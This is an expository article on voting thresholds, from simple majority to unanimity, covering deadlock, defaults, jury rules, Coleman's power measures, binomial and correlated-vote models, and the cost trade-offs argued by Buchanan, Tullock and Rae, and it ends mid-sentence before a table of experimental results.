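# Majority thresholds from simple majority to unanimity: deadlock, delay and the quality of group decisions

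## Thresholds, defaults and deadlines

A voting threshold is the number of members who must back an option before a group adopts it. Juries, parliaments, company boards and treaty conferences all use thresholds, which can range from just over half the members to all of them. A higher threshold makes it harder for a group to act over the objections of many of its members, but it also makes the group more likely to reach its deadline without a decision.

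Suppose a committee of nine must fill a post before its funding lapses at the end of the month. The committee votes once a week and has four ballots left. On the first, five members vote for Ada, three for Bruno and one for Chen. If five votes are enough, Ada is appointed. If the rules require six, at least one member must change sides in the next three weeks. If they require nine, at least four must, and any member can keep the post empty by refusing to agree.

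Here n is the number of members (9 in this example), q is the threshold and T is the number of rounds left before the deadline (4 in this example). A *simple majority* is more than half the members, so q = 5 in a group of nine. *Unanimity* means q = n, and a *supermajority* is any requirement between the two. The share q/n can be used to compare groups of different sizes, but q must be a whole number, so a two-thirds rule gives q = 6 in a group of nine and q = 7 in a group of ten.

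A threshold stated as a share also needs a denominator. Flater (2024), in *Measuring social consensus*, an article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists four: all seats, filled seats, members present, and members who actually vote. Suppose that five of the nine members vote yes, two vote no and two abstain. Five is 71% of the votes cast but only 56% of the members, so the proposal passes under a two-thirds rule only if abstentions are left out of the denominator. If the denominator is the whole membership, an abstention has the same effect as a no.

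The *default* is what happens if no option has reached q by the deadline. For the committee, the post stays empty and the money goes back. *Deadlock* means that no option reaches q in time, so the default applies. *Decisiveness* is the probability that some option reaches q in time, and *delay* is the number of rounds a group uses before its decision, if it reaches one.

Average delay can be misleading without a measure of decisiveness. Suppose that, of a hundred committees like this one, 95 fill the post with q = 5, after one extra ballot on average. With q = 9 only 30 do, all on the first ballot, because everyone happened to like the same candidate. Average delay is then shorter under unanimity, but only because the average excludes the 70 committees that never decided.

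### One-way and two-way decisions

In a one-way decision, a proposal needs q of n votes to pass, and otherwise the status quo stands. This means n − q + 1 members are enough to block it. For example, three quarters of the states, or 38 of 50, must ratify an amendment to the US Constitution, so 13 states can stop one by doing nothing.

In a two-way decision, each side needs q votes to win, so it is possible that neither does. A familiar example is a jury that must be unanimous either to convict or to acquit. Flater's formal version has separate tests for acceptance and rejection, and classes a vote that passes neither as a measured absence of consensus. With n members there are n + 1 possible splits between yes and no, and 2q − n − 1 of them produce no winner. The numbers for the committee of nine, voting yes or no on a single candidate, are as follows.

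| Threshold q | Share q/n | Members who can block a one-way proposal | Splits (of 10) with no winner in a two-way vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 67% | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 78% | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 89% | 2 | 6 |
| 9 | 100% | 1 | 8 |

These are counts of splits and not probabilities. A committee whose members mostly agree will rarely land on the awkward ones.

Goodin and List (2006), in *Special majorities rationalized*, discuss the same distinction under the names asymmetrical and symmetrical special-majority rules. They argue that the common complaint that supermajorities are arbitrary and conservative applies only to the asymmetrical, one-way kind. A symmetrical rule treats both sides alike but often gives no verdict. Their answer seems right as far as it goes, but if the status quo continues when neither side wins, the default brings back the conservative bias. When a vote fails,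 as Flater points out, the lack of support for every option on offer is not evidence of a consensus for the status quo.

The committee's choice between Ada, Bruno and Chen works like a two-way decision with a third option. Since q is more than half of n and each member has one vote, at most one candidate can reach q. But if the chair puts the candidates to a yes-or-no vote one at a time, more than one could have enough support. Six members might accept Ada and seven might accept Bruno, and if the first to pass gets the job, Ada wins because her name came up first. Flater lists this bias towards early options among the faults of sequential voting, along with the worse fault that the group may reject every option and end up with the default, even though its task was to choose.

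### What a missed threshold means

Nine jurors out of fifteen want to convict, and the law requires ten. Whether that jury has deadlocked depends entirely on the default.

Scottish criminal juries have 15 members, and for a long time a simple majority could convict. In the High Court of Justiciary's *Appeal by Ryan McConville against HMA* (2024), the Crown described the usual direction to jurors that they could not convict unless at least eight of them favoured guilty. Section 65 of the *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* raised the number for trials from 1 January 2026. A conviction now takes 10 votes on a jury of 14 or 15, 9 on a jury of 13 and 8 on a jury of 12, which is two-thirds rounded up. Without that majority, the jury "must return a verdict of not guilty".

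The reform raised the required share of votes (q/n) from 53% to 67% but left decisiveness at 1, because every split of fifteen votes still ends in guilty or not guilty. Juries that divide 8–7 or 9–6 for guilt now acquit instead of convicting.

The same Act abolished "not proven", a third verdict that also acquitted. In the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*, Justice Secretary Angela Constance defended the two changes together as "proportionate and balanced". The Law Society of Scotland thought the new threshold too low. In its *New laws send criminal justice system into uncharted waters* (2025), published the day the bill passed by 71 votes to 46, Stuart Munro objected that a court could now convict someone whose guilt five jurors seriously doubted. He said every other system with two verdicts requires unanimity or something close to it.

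Munro's comparison is fair on the threshold but leaves out the default. In England and Wales, under *The Criminal Procedure Rules 2020*, a jury must first try for unanimity, and after at least two hours the court may accept a verdict of guilty or not guilty on which 10 of 12 jurors agree. A Scottish defendant needs only six votes out of 15 to be acquitted. Scotland therefore has a lower threshold for conviction but makes acquittal much easier. Nobody yet knows how these differences balance out in practice, and the WS Society's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* (2026) reported in June 2026 that the effects still awaited a full assessment. Because both changes began on the same day, their effects will be hard to separate.

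A divided jury in most US states produces a mistrial. The federal rule is typical. Under OpenJurist's *18 USC Appendix Rule 31* a verdict must be unanimous, and if the jurors cannot agree the court may declare a mistrial and the government may try the defendant again. Povilonis (2026), in a law review article, quotes the retrial provision as current. Oregon is an exception, with a different threshold for each side. According to the Oregon Supreme Court's *Media Release* (2021), the US Supreme Court's insistence on unanimous convictions did not reach acquittals, so an Oregon jury needs 12 votes to convict and only 10 to acquit. Nine of the 13 possible splits then leave it without a verdict, against 11 of 13 where both sides need all twelve. (How often real juries hang is another matter.)

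A lower threshold does not by itself prevent deadlock. Under the *Courts Reform (Scotland) Act 2014*, a civil jury in the sheriff court, the local court, may decide by simple majority at any time. If it has not done so after three hours, the sheriff may discharge it and order a trial before another jury. Scottish criminal juries cannot deadlock, even though their threshold is two-thirds.

Defaults differ sharply in death-penalty cases. The Death Penalty Information Center (2018) found that when a sentencing jury failed to reach unanimity, 22 states and the federal government automatically imposed a life sentence, five states allowed a new hearing before another jury, and Indiana and Missouri left the decision to the judge. In October 2017 a Missouri jury split 11–1 in favour of life for Marvin Rice, and the judge sentenced him to death. In most other death-penalty states, the same vote would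 have led to an automatic life sentence.

Changing q can matter just as much, even when the votes stay the same. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Sentencing Practices and the Death Penalty* (2026) describes the case of Michael James Jackson, whom a Florida jury voted 8–4 to send to death row in 2007. He won a new sentencing hearing. By the time it took place, Florida had lowered its threshold from unanimity to 8 of 12, so a second 8–4 vote, which would have meant a life sentence a year earlier, returned him to death row.

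A workable test is whether the default settles the question the group had to decide. An acquittal settles whether the verdict is guilty or not guilty, but a mistrial does not, and an empty post does not settle who should fill it. In legislation, the default sometimes settles the question and sometimes does not. A parliament that votes down a new tax has decided against the tax, but one that votes down every budget until the money runs out has not decided on a budget, even though the law stays the same in both cases.

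### Four meanings of quality

A group that decides in time may still decide badly, and writers on voting mean at least four different things by a bad decision.

The *total benefit* of an option is the sum of what all members gain or lose by it, compared with the default. The *harm to those outvoted* counts only the losses of members who voted against it. Suppose Ada's appointment would give each of her five supporters 2 points and take 1 point from each of the other four members. With q = 5 she gets the job, for a total benefit of 10 − 4 = 6 and a harm of 4. With q = 9 the post stays empty and both figures are 0, so unanimity protects the minority but forgoes 6 points of total benefit. If each opponent would lose 3 points instead of 1, the total benefit of appointing her is 10 − 12 = −2, and unanimity does better on both measures. The ballots are identical in the two cases because a vote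 doesn't show how much the voter cares, and this creates the tension between the losses from being outvoted and the losses from not deciding.

*Correctness* applies where there is a fact to get right, such as whether the defendant committed the crime. If jurors vote as they did before, raising the threshold for conviction alone frees more innocent defendants and more guilty ones. Making both verdicts hard to reach reduces both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, as Justia's *Should Acquittals Require Unanimity* (2020) argues, but some trials then end in mistrials. No single threshold is best for correctness in general. *Are qualified majority rules special?* derives the best threshold for a group whose members want the same thing and differ only in judgment. That threshold depends on the initial bias towards the status quo, the members' ability and the size of the group.

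*Initial support* is the number of members who favoured the adopted option before anyone pressured them. If Bruno's and Chen's backers give way in the fourth week, the minutes will show a 9–0 vote for Ada, but her initial support was five. In the Abilene paradox, which Flater mentions, a group consents to something that none of its members supports, so initial support is zero even though the vote is unanimous.

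All four measures apply only to the option the group adopts, which makes strict rules look better than they are. A committee that appoints only when all nine members agree may make excellent appointments but leave most of its posts empty. A fair comparison between thresholds must also value the default.

### Thresholds and consensus

Many organisations claim to decide by consensus, but the word does not correspond to a fixed value of q between 5 and 9. Flater notes that for the G20 consensus means unanimity, so one vote against blocks a decision. The International Organization for Standardization sets no value of q. It defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important interest, and adds that this need not mean unanimity.

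The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has gone furthest in working out what such a rule involves, which it calls "rough consensus". Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that the IETF doesn't vote because anyone may take part, so there is no list of members and hence no n. Requiring full agreement would let one stubborn person stop the work by repeating "No!". The chair of a working group therefore decides whether the group has truly considered and answered each objection. Resnick imagines a chair who asks whether everyone is happy with format A, then with format B, hears objections to both, and concludes that the group is stuck. He suggests asking "Can anyone not live with choice A?" instead, because this separates what people merely dislike from what they think will not work. He accepts the odd consequence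 that a hundred people in favour and five against may fall short of rough consensus, while five in favour and a hundred against may reach it.

*Making Decisions in the IETF*, a draft by Nottingham and Resnick (2026), would write more of this into procedure. A proposal would need substantial support, but no exact proportion. The chair would either uphold a persistent objection or discount it with reasons, and participants could appeal against either ruling. If the chair upheld the objection, the group would have to revise the proposal, deal with the objection or put off the decision. The draft is still a proposal and expires in January 2027.

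Suppose Chen's one supporter on the committee says that Ada lacks a licence the job requires. Whether or not this is true, Ada wins with q = 5 and loses with q = 9. Under the IETF's practice, somebody checks. If she has no licence, eight votes in her favour are not enough; if she has one, the objection does not block her. This takes away the power of the *holdout*, a member who withholds a needed vote to get a better deal or to block, and gives much of it to the chair. Flater cites a case study by Andersson and colleagues of Swedish participants in an international security standard, where most members stayed silent and a small active group judged when resistance was too strong. One case cannot show how common this is, but it shows that a group without a formal threshold can still have someone who decides when agreement is sufficient, and that outsiders cannot work out such a group's decisiveness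 from n and q.

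## How the chance of a decision falls as the threshold rises

When a group does count votes, n, q and how the members are likely to vote determine its decisiveness. In the simplest model, each of the n members independently votes yes with the same probability p, and the proposal passes if at least q of them vote yes.

Take the chance of exactly k yes votes first. Any particular set of k members votes yes, while everyone else votes no, with probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. There are C(n, k) such sets, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. Adding up every k that meets the threshold gives the binomial formula:

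P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = q, q + 1, …, n

Suppose the committee of nine votes on whether to appoint Ada, each member has a 60% chance of voting yes, and q = 7. There are 36 ways to pick seven supporters, and each has a probability of 0.6⁷ × 0.4², or about 0.0045, so the chance of exactly seven yes votes is 16%. The chance of eight is 6%, and the chance of nine is 1%. Ada therefore has a 23% chance of being appointed.

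| Threshold q (n = 9) | Chance of passing, p = 0.6 | Chance of passing, p = 0.8 | p needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 98% | 50% |
| 6 | 48% | 91% | 61% |
| 7 | 23% | 74% | 71% |
| 8 | 7% | 44% | 82% |
| 9 | 1% | 13% | 93% |

Raising the threshold from q to q + 1 votes changes the result only if exactly q members vote yes. Each extra vote therefore lowers the chance of a decision by the probability of exactly q yes votes, which is highest when q is near the expected number, n × p. At p = 0.8 the committee can expect about seven yes votes. Going from 5 to 6 lowers the chance of a decision by only 7 percentage points, while going from 7 to 8 lowers it by 30, as does going from 8 to 9. At p = 0.6 the expected number is between five and six, so the first two steps up from a simple majority lower the chance most.

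In practice, some members are harder to convince than others, and this matters a great deal under unanimity. Suppose eight members each have a 95% chance of supporting Ada and the ninth has a 10% chance. With q = 9, her chance of getting the job is 7%, since it can't be higher than the least willing member's 10% chance of supporting her. With q = 8, it is 69%.

### Coleman's power to act

The sociologist James Coleman wanted a measure of a voting rule that did not depend on any particular proposal. *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman 1968, published in 1971) defines the *power of a collectivity to act* as the share of all possible patterns of yes and no votes in which the proposal passes, with each pattern counted once. Nine members can vote in 2⁹ = 512 ways. The proposal passes in 256 of these (50%) when q = 5, 130 (25%) when q = 6, 46 (9%) when q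 = 7, 10 (2%) when q = 8 and one (0.2%) when q = 9.

These binomial figures assume p = 0.5, but Coleman did not think that people vote at random. He wrote that the measure gave no basis for predicting behaviour, though it was a useful input to predictions. Leech (2002), in *The use of Coleman's power indices to inform the choice of voting rule*, defends giving every combination of votes equal weight because each member has the right to vote either way. That is a fair defence of the measure as a description of rules, but the measure can overstate the loss from a higher threshold for popular proposals. Moving from q = 5 to q = 7 cuts Coleman's power to act by more than four fifths, but a proposal with p = 0.8 loses only a quarter of its chance of passing.

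Coleman also defined two measures of an individual member's power. The power to prevent action is the share of passing patterns that would fail if the member switched to no. The power to initiate action is the share of failing patterns that would pass if the member switched to yes. Raising the threshold increases the first and reduces the second. In the committee of nine, both are 27% with q = 5. With q = 7, the power to prevent is 61% and the power to initiate is 6%, and under unanimity they are 100% and 0.2%.

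According to Leech, this trade-off came up in the 1940s, when Britain and the United States were designing the International Monetary Fund. The Americans, who had 33% of the votes, wanted major decisions to need four fifths, which would give them a veto. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British side, pointed out that the same rule would make it harder for the Americans to get changes they wanted. The Americans won the argument. By the time Leech wrote, special decisions needed 85% of the votes. He calculated that at this level the five largest members had close to zero power of any kind, except that the United States could block any of these decisions.

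Vetoes can matter more than the threshold itself. Coleman's analysis showed that the United Nations Security Council was "nearly immobilized" from the start, and that enlargement weakened it further. The original Council had 11 members and needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. All five vote yes in only one pattern out of 32, so the power to act could not exceed 3.1%, and it works out at 2.8%. After the enlargement of 1965, with nine votes needed out of 15, it was 2.6%. Had there been no vetoes, the same change would have raised it from 27% to 30%. (These figures count a permanent member's abstention as a no, although in practice it does not block a resolution.)

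In a two-way decision at p = 0.5, yes and no are equally likely to reach q, so the probability of deadlock is 1 minus twice Coleman's measure. For the committee of nine, it is 0%, 49%, 82%, 96% and 99.6% as q rises from 5 to 9. Deadlock is most likely when opinion is evenly balanced. If each member votes for a given side with probability 0.8, the figures are 0%, 8%, 26%, 56% and 87%.

A jury of 12 that needs ten votes for either verdict would deadlock in 96% of trials if each juror voted by flipping a coin. Courts avoid this partly because jurors have all heard the same evidence, so their votes are far from independent.

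### When opinions move together

Some proposals are better than others, and most members can tell. One way to model this is to let p vary between proposals while members vote independently once p is fixed. *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* calls this a "common belief" model. Its example is a strongly Catholic country, where voters' views on abortion may be closely linked but their views on motorway speed limits may not be.

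If p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, then every possible number of yes votes is equally likely. To see why, suppose each member has a standard, a random number between 0 and 1, and votes yes if p is above it. With nine members there are ten random numbers, the nine standards and p, and p is equally likely to hold any rank among them. The number of yes votes is the number of standards below p, so each count from 0 to 9 has a chance of one in ten. With n members and a threshold of q yes votes, the proposal passes with probability (n − q + 1)/(n + 1).

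| Threshold q (n = 9) | Passes, p fixed at 0.5 | Passes, p anywhere from 0 to 1 | Two-way deadlock, p fixed at 0.5 | Two-way deadlock, p anywhere from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 25% | 40% | 49% | 20% |
| 7 | 9% | 30% | 82% | 40% |
| 8 | 2% | 20% | 96% | 60% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 10% | 99.6% | 80% |

The average p is 0.5 in every column, and each member's vote on its own is as unpredictable as before. But two members vote the same way two thirds of the time when p varies, compared with half the time when it is fixed. This makes unanimity about fifty times more likely, and the chance of a decision falls in a straight line as the threshold rises, rather than steeply.

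The effect of correlation can also be expressed as an effective number of voters. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that if the correlation between any two members' votes is γ, the share of yes votes among n members is as spread out as it would be among n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. In the variable case γ is one third, so the committee of nine is equivalent to about two and a half independent voters. However many members it adds, that number will never exceed three.

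Correlation between members' opinions lowers the chance of passing under a lenient rule and raises it under a strict one. Suppose that all nine members support four proposals in five and all oppose the fifth. The average p is 0.8, and because the members always agree, 80% of proposals pass whatever the threshold. Nine independent members with p = 0.8 would pass 98% of proposals with q = 5 but only 13% with q = 9.

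Kirsch (2017), in *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems*, uses a theorem by Bruno de Finetti to show that this way of modelling correlation is very general. If the members are interchangeable, and the group could be enlarged indefinitely without changing that, then any pattern of voting is equivalent to drawing p at random and letting members vote independently. The condition that members are interchangeable rules out political parties, however. Where both conditions hold, the open question is how p varies across the proposals that a group considers.

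The US Supreme Court has nine members and decides by simple majority, so its justices don't need to be unanimous, but they agree far more often than independent voters would. Lee, Broedersz and Bialek (2013), in *Statistical mechanics of the US Supreme Court*, found that 36% of votes were unanimous on average across 18 periods in which the Court's membership stayed the same. They calculated that if the justices of the 1994 to 2004 Court had voted independently, about 1% of votes would have been unanimous and 5–4 would have been the most common result. In fact, unanimous votes were twice as common as 5–4 splits, and the votes of every pair of justices were positively correlated, even those of justices at opposite ideological ends.

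More recent figures are similar. According to the website SCOTUSblog, 42% of the Court's opinions in the 2024–25 term were unanimous. *Strong consensus on US Supreme Court spans a century* (2017) combines 36 justices from 24 line-ups into an imaginary "Super Court" and estimates a 10% chance that all 36 would agree. If they voted independently, the chance would be less than one in 30 billion.

The Court is a favourable case for unanimity, because justices share a legal training and discuss cases with each other, so some of their agreement may come from persuasion. Agreement also varies with the question. KEYT, an American broadcaster, reported that the biggest decisions, which tend to come in the last days of a term, are rarely unanimous. How often a group agrees on routine matters is therefore a poor guide to how often it could decide divisive ones under a unanimity rule.

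### Larger groups

Suppose the threshold stays at two thirds while the group grows. If each member independently has a 60% chance of voting yes, the proposal passes 48% of the time with 9 members, 12% with 90 and almost never with 900. If each member's chance is 70%, the figures are 73%, 79% and 99%. The difference between 60% and 70% therefore matters much more in a large assembly than in a small committee.

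This happens because the share of yes votes varies less as the group grows. Its average is p, and its typical distance from p (the standard deviation) is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.6, that distance is 16 percentage points for nine members and 1.6 points for 900. The gap between 60% and the required 67% is 7 points for both groups. For nine members this is less than half a standard deviation, which chance can easily close, but for 900 it is about four. In a large group, passage is therefore almost certain if p is above q/n and almost impossible if it is below.

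If each member votes yes with probability p = 0.5, Kirsch finds that the chance of passing is at most e^(−2n(q/n − ½)²), where n is the number of members and q the number of yes votes required. With 90 members and a two-thirds threshold, that is under 0.7%. He links this result to the enlargement of the EU Council, whose power to act, in Coleman's sense, shrank as members joined.

If every member votes yes with a fixed probability, a larger group always makes a proposal more likely to fail under unanimity, but under simple majority it does so only if that probability is below one half (Miller and Vanberg, 2014, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*).

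If p varies from proposal to proposal, a large group still passes those with p above q/n and rejects the others, so the chance of passing is the share of proposals with p above q/n. When p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, that share is 1 − q/n, or one third under a two-thirds rule, however large the group becomes. How many more proposals a higher threshold blocks in a large group therefore depends on how much support proposals usually have. If most have support between 55% and 65%, moving from a simple majority to two thirds blocks nearly all of those, but it blocks almost none if support is usually either 30% or 90%.

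### Votes that come in blocs

The model also breaks down when members belong to parties, because they agree to vote together. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) gives an example with three voters who hold 4, 2 and 1 votes, which could be the seats of three disciplined parties in a council of seven. Of the eight possible patterns of yes and no votes, 50% pass a proposal when the threshold q is 4 votes, 37.5% when it is 5, 25% when it is 6 and 12.5% when it is 7. With seven independent members, the shares would be 50%, 23%, 6% and 0.8%. Although the share is 50% in both councils at q = 4, the largest party decides every outcome alone in the council of parties.

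Millar-Sáez, Ormazábal and Astudillo (2026), in *Parliamentary Efficiency under Majority and Supermajority Rules*, simulated a parliament of 1,000 members with two parties and a varying number of independents. Party members always backed their own party's bills and voted as a bloc on the others, while independents decided individually on every bill. If the larger party has 60% of the party seats, their formulas imply that it can pass its bills unaided with up to 165 independents under simple majority and up to 45 under a four-sevenths rule. Under a three-fifths rule, it needs outside votes even when there are no independents.

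A typical bill won the votes of about a quarter of the independents. Under a two-thirds rule, with more than about 440 independents, that quarter and both parties together were too few to pass a bill, and the parliament came close to deadlock. Under simple majority, this happened above about 665. These figures depend on how the simulation placed independents at random, and real independents may be easier to win over. It is safer to conclude only that adding members whose p is well below q/n makes a strict rule much harder to meet.

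### What fixed probabilities leave out

All these calculations assume that p, each member's chance of voting yes, stays the same when the threshold q changes. Miller and Vanberg in effect tested this when they asked 101 students to divide sums of money in groups of three or seven. One member's proposal went to a vote, and if it failed, the money shrank by half before the next round. In groups of seven under simple majority, members other than the proposer voted yes 59% of the time. Under unanimity all six of them had to agree, so if they had voted independently at the same rate, about 4% of first-round proposals would have passed.

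The actual figure under unanimity was 67%, compared with 75% under simple majority. It was higher than predicted mainly because the rate of yes votes rose to 91% under unanimity, where proposers offered a share to everyone whose vote they needed. Six independent votes at that rate would all be yes only 57% of the time. The rest of the gap probably arose because votes were correlated, with some offers good enough to please the whole group and others poor enough to put off several members at once.

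The calculation also leaves out repeated voting over time. If the committee's four ballots were independent, with p = 0.6 and q = 7, the chance of appointing Ada would rise from 23% on one ballot to 65% over the month. But members who voted against her last week will mostly do so again, unless a colleague persuades them or the approaching deadline makes an empty post look worse.

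## The cost of being outvoted and the cost of not deciding

A group that raises its threshold decides less often, but fewer of its members have to live with measures they voted against. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treated this trade-off as a problem of minimising costs in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagined someone choosing a threshold for a class of future decisions without knowing which side they would be on in each. The central chapter, available on Econlib as *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, divides the costs this person should expect into external costs and decision costs.

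*External costs* are a member's losses from decisions that other members make against their wishes, so quality here means less harm to those outvoted. These costs are highest when any one member can decide alone (q = 1). If any resident of a town could order repairs to their own street and charge them to everyone's property tax, each would weigh the full benefit against a small share of the bill, and the town would repair far too many streets. External costs fall as q rises and reach zero under unanimity, because members veto whatever would hurt them.

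*Decision costs* are the time and effort that members spend on reaching agreement, plus the value of the agreements they never reach, so they include the cost of deadlock. They rise slowly at first, because when q is well below n, the others can turn to somebody else if one member asks too much. Close to unanimity, the others have few or no alternatives, so each member can demand more in return for consent. Buchanan and Tullock thought that decision costs might approach infinity in large groups that require unanimity.

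The best threshold minimizes the sum of external costs and decision costs. Raising q lowers this sum as long as one more required vote cuts external costs by more than it adds to decision costs.

Suppose the committee of nine votes on spending plans, a new one on each ballot, until one passes. Each member independently has a 60% chance of supporting any plan. Members who voted against the plan that passes lose 10 points, and every member loses 0.1 points per ballot. If passing a plan takes seven votes (q = 7), a plan passes on 23% of ballots, so the committee needs 4.3 ballots on average. On average, 18% of members oppose the plan that passes, so the expected external cost is 1.84 points per member.

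| Threshold q (n = 9) | Average ballots | External cost | Decision cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 3.24 | 0.14 | 3.38 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 2.61 | 0.21 | 2.82 |
| 7 | 4.3 | 1.84 | 0.43 | 2.27 |
| 8 | 14.2 | 0.95 | 1.42 | 2.37 |
| 9 | 99.2 | 0 | 9.92 | 9.92 |

Seven votes is the best threshold in this example. Simple majority would be best if each ballot cost 1 point, and eight votes would be best if it cost 0.02. Unanimity is best only if a ballot costs less than about 0.01 points, a thousandth of what an outvoted member loses. The example leaves out deadlines and holdouts, both of which would make unanimity look worse.

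### What moves the two curves

The external-cost curve depends on the stakes. Where a group can take away people's property, external costs stay high until q is close to n, and Buchanan and Tullock expected people to insist on something near unanimity. Their example is permission to depart from a zoning plan. Some American municipalities let any 20% of nearby owners block such a change, so in effect 80% had to consent. In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making* (on Econlib), they explain why getting 80% is much easier than getting 100%. A stubborn owner who is offered compensation will hesitate to refuse it, since there may not be enough other objectors to block the change.

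Group size mostly affects decision costs. A simple majority is 51 people in a community of 100 and 501 in a community of 1,000, and assembling 501 takes more work. If expected external costs are about the same in both communities, the smaller one should choose a higher share q/n.

Diversity raises both cost curves, so it doesn't clearly favor a higher or lower threshold. Members who know little about one another's tastes bargain harder and have more to fear from being outvoted. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that divided societies should decide fewer things collectively, but this follows only if people would fare better under private arrangements. They argued more convincingly that charging the users of a public service lowers external costs and therefore reduces the need for a high threshold.

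They saw nothing special about simple majority, because neither curve has to bend sharply at one half. *The Value of Formalism* (Dougherty, Edward and Ragan 2013) recounts a reply by the economist Dennis Mueller. If 40 votes out of 100 are enough, 43 members can pass a tax for street repairs and 45 can then repeal it. Decision costs should therefore jump as soon as q drops to half or below, which often gives simple majority the lowest total cost. Dougherty and colleagues object that a later vote can't reverse every decision. Four of the nine US Supreme Court justices are enough to grant a case a hearing, and the other five cannot cancel it.

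### Rae's case for simple majority

The political scientist Douglas Rae doubted that external costs and decision costs could be added on a single scale. In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (1969), he instead looked for the threshold that makes a member least likely to be disappointed. A member is disappointed if the group rejects a measure they want, which Rae called Event A, or adopts one they oppose, which he called Event B.

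Rae assumed that each member is as likely to favour a measure as to oppose it, independently of the others, and that nobody is indifferent. He also gave every disappointment equal weight, so an unwanted status quo counts as much as an unwanted change. Leaving out the case where everybody votes no, there are 2ⁿ − 1 equally likely patterns of votes. The number in which a given member is disappointed is:

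Event A: Σ C(n − 1, f − 1), summed over f = 1, …, q − 1

Event B: Σ C(n − 1, f), summed over f = q, …, n − 1

With nine members there are 511 voting patterns. The outcome goes against a given member's vote in 186 of them (36%) when a proposal needs five yes votes to pass, in 228 (45%) when it needs seven and in 255 (50%) when it needs all nine. Thresholds below five are also worse than five, and a threshold of one is as bad as unanimity. Rae concluded that simple majority is best, and Taylor (1969) proved it in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*.

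The disagreement with Buchanan and Tullock is clear if the committee of nine votes once on a measure that each member has a 60% chance of supporting.

| Threshold q (n = 9, p = 0.6) | Members hit by a measure they opposed | Members denied a measure they wanted | Members who dislike the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 10% | 34% |
| 6 | 13% | 24% | 37% |
| 7 | 4% | 41% | 45% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 54% | 54% |
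| 9 | 0% | 59% | 59% |

Unanimity is the best choice if only the first column of percentages counts, and simple majority is if only the last does.

For the average member, Rae's conclusion holds for any value of p. Raising the requirement from q votes to q + 1 changes the result only when exactly q members vote yes. The proposal then fails instead of passing, which spares the n − q opponents but disappoints the q supporters. When q is more than half of n, this disappoints more people than it spares.

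The result does depend on the equal weights. If an unwanted change hurts w times as much as an unwanted status quo, raising the threshold from q to q + 1 votes is worthwhile only if w(n − q) is greater than q. In the committee of nine, going from five votes to six requires w to be above 1.25, from six to seven above 2, from seven to eight above 3.5, and from eight to nine above 8. The best share q/n is therefore about w/(1 + w), which is two thirds when unwanted changes hurt twice as much and three quarters when they hurt three times as much. Unanimity among 100 members is justified only if unwanted changes hurt more than 99 times as much.

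Rae suggested that a conservative would give Event B more weight. Another reason to do so is that some decisions can't be reversed. A group that declines to demolish a building can vote on it again next year, but it can't undo a demolition. When the default is the worse outcome, as when a government runs out of money, w falls below 1. The formula would then give a threshold below half, and Mueller's problem of contradictory decisions would return.

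An average over all members can hide a group that always loses. If the same four members of the committee vote together against the other five, the four lose every time with q = 5. Buchanan and Tullock admitted that their reasoning also fails when a society has fixed camps and one has the advantage. Rae calculated that members of a committee of five, voting independently under simple majority, get their way 11 times in 16. If three of them agree to settle every question by a vote among themselves and then vote as a bloc, those three get their way 12 times in 16 and the other two only 8.

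### Does unanimity minimise external costs?

If reaching agreement cost nothing, Buchanan and Tullock argued in Econlib's *The Rule of Unanimity*, a rational person would always support unanimity. Dougherty and colleagues tested the claim by simulating 100 voters. In their first case, 35 voters tended to lose from a proposal, 30 to break even and 35 to gain, and all of them sometimes misjudged their own interests. In a single yes-or-no vote, external costs fell steeply as the threshold rose from 45 to 55 votes and were close to zero above 55. A threshold of 60 therefore protected people about as well as unanimity, because a proposal with only about half the voters behind it almost never reached 60 votes.

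When more voters stood to gain, it took a higher threshold to bring external costs down. A group that expects some proposals to be popular but harmful to a few members therefore has a reason to set its threshold above 60 percent.

The voters then voted on a series of proposals, each better for everyone than the last, until one passed. Every round cost each voter 0.01, on a scale where the groups' average gains started between −0.3 and 0.3. If those averages rose by 0.1 a round, total costs were lowest at q = 95 for a typical voter and at q = 99 for a member of the worst-placed group. If the improvements shrank from round to round, the best thresholds were 82 and 88. Multiplying the cost of each round by ten lowered these thresholds much further.

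External costs can also rise with the threshold. In another simulation, each new proposal was better for half the voters and worse for the other half. Between about 40 and 50 required votes, a higher threshold only delayed agreement until the proposal had become more harmful to the losing half. Above 50, nothing passed in 10,000 rounds. Total costs were lowest at any threshold from 1 to 37. Unanimity kept external costs at zero only because nothing passed, and the repeated failed votes made total costs very high.

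The simulated voters always voted for what they thought was good for them and never held out for more. The model leaves out the bargaining that Buchanan and Tullock expected to make decision costs rise steeply near unanimity. Its thresholds of 95 and 99 are therefore probably too high for real groups.

### Groups that choose their own threshold

In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) tested how people respond to the two costs by letting them set q themselves. They had 17 groups of five participants at an American university play nine rounds each. In every round the group first decided how many yes votes it would require, from one to five. A randomly chosen proposer then suggested a point on a 100-by-100 grid. Each member had a different favourite point and started with $30. The external cost was the money a member lost for every unit of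 distance between that point and the group's choice.

To create a decision cost, the researchers made the proposer pay out of the group's earnings to reveal each member's vote until there were enough yes votes. After three failed votes or two minutes, the round ended and everyone got nothing. The researchers varied the distance penalty and the price of revealing a vote, and the average threshold participants chose changed as follows.

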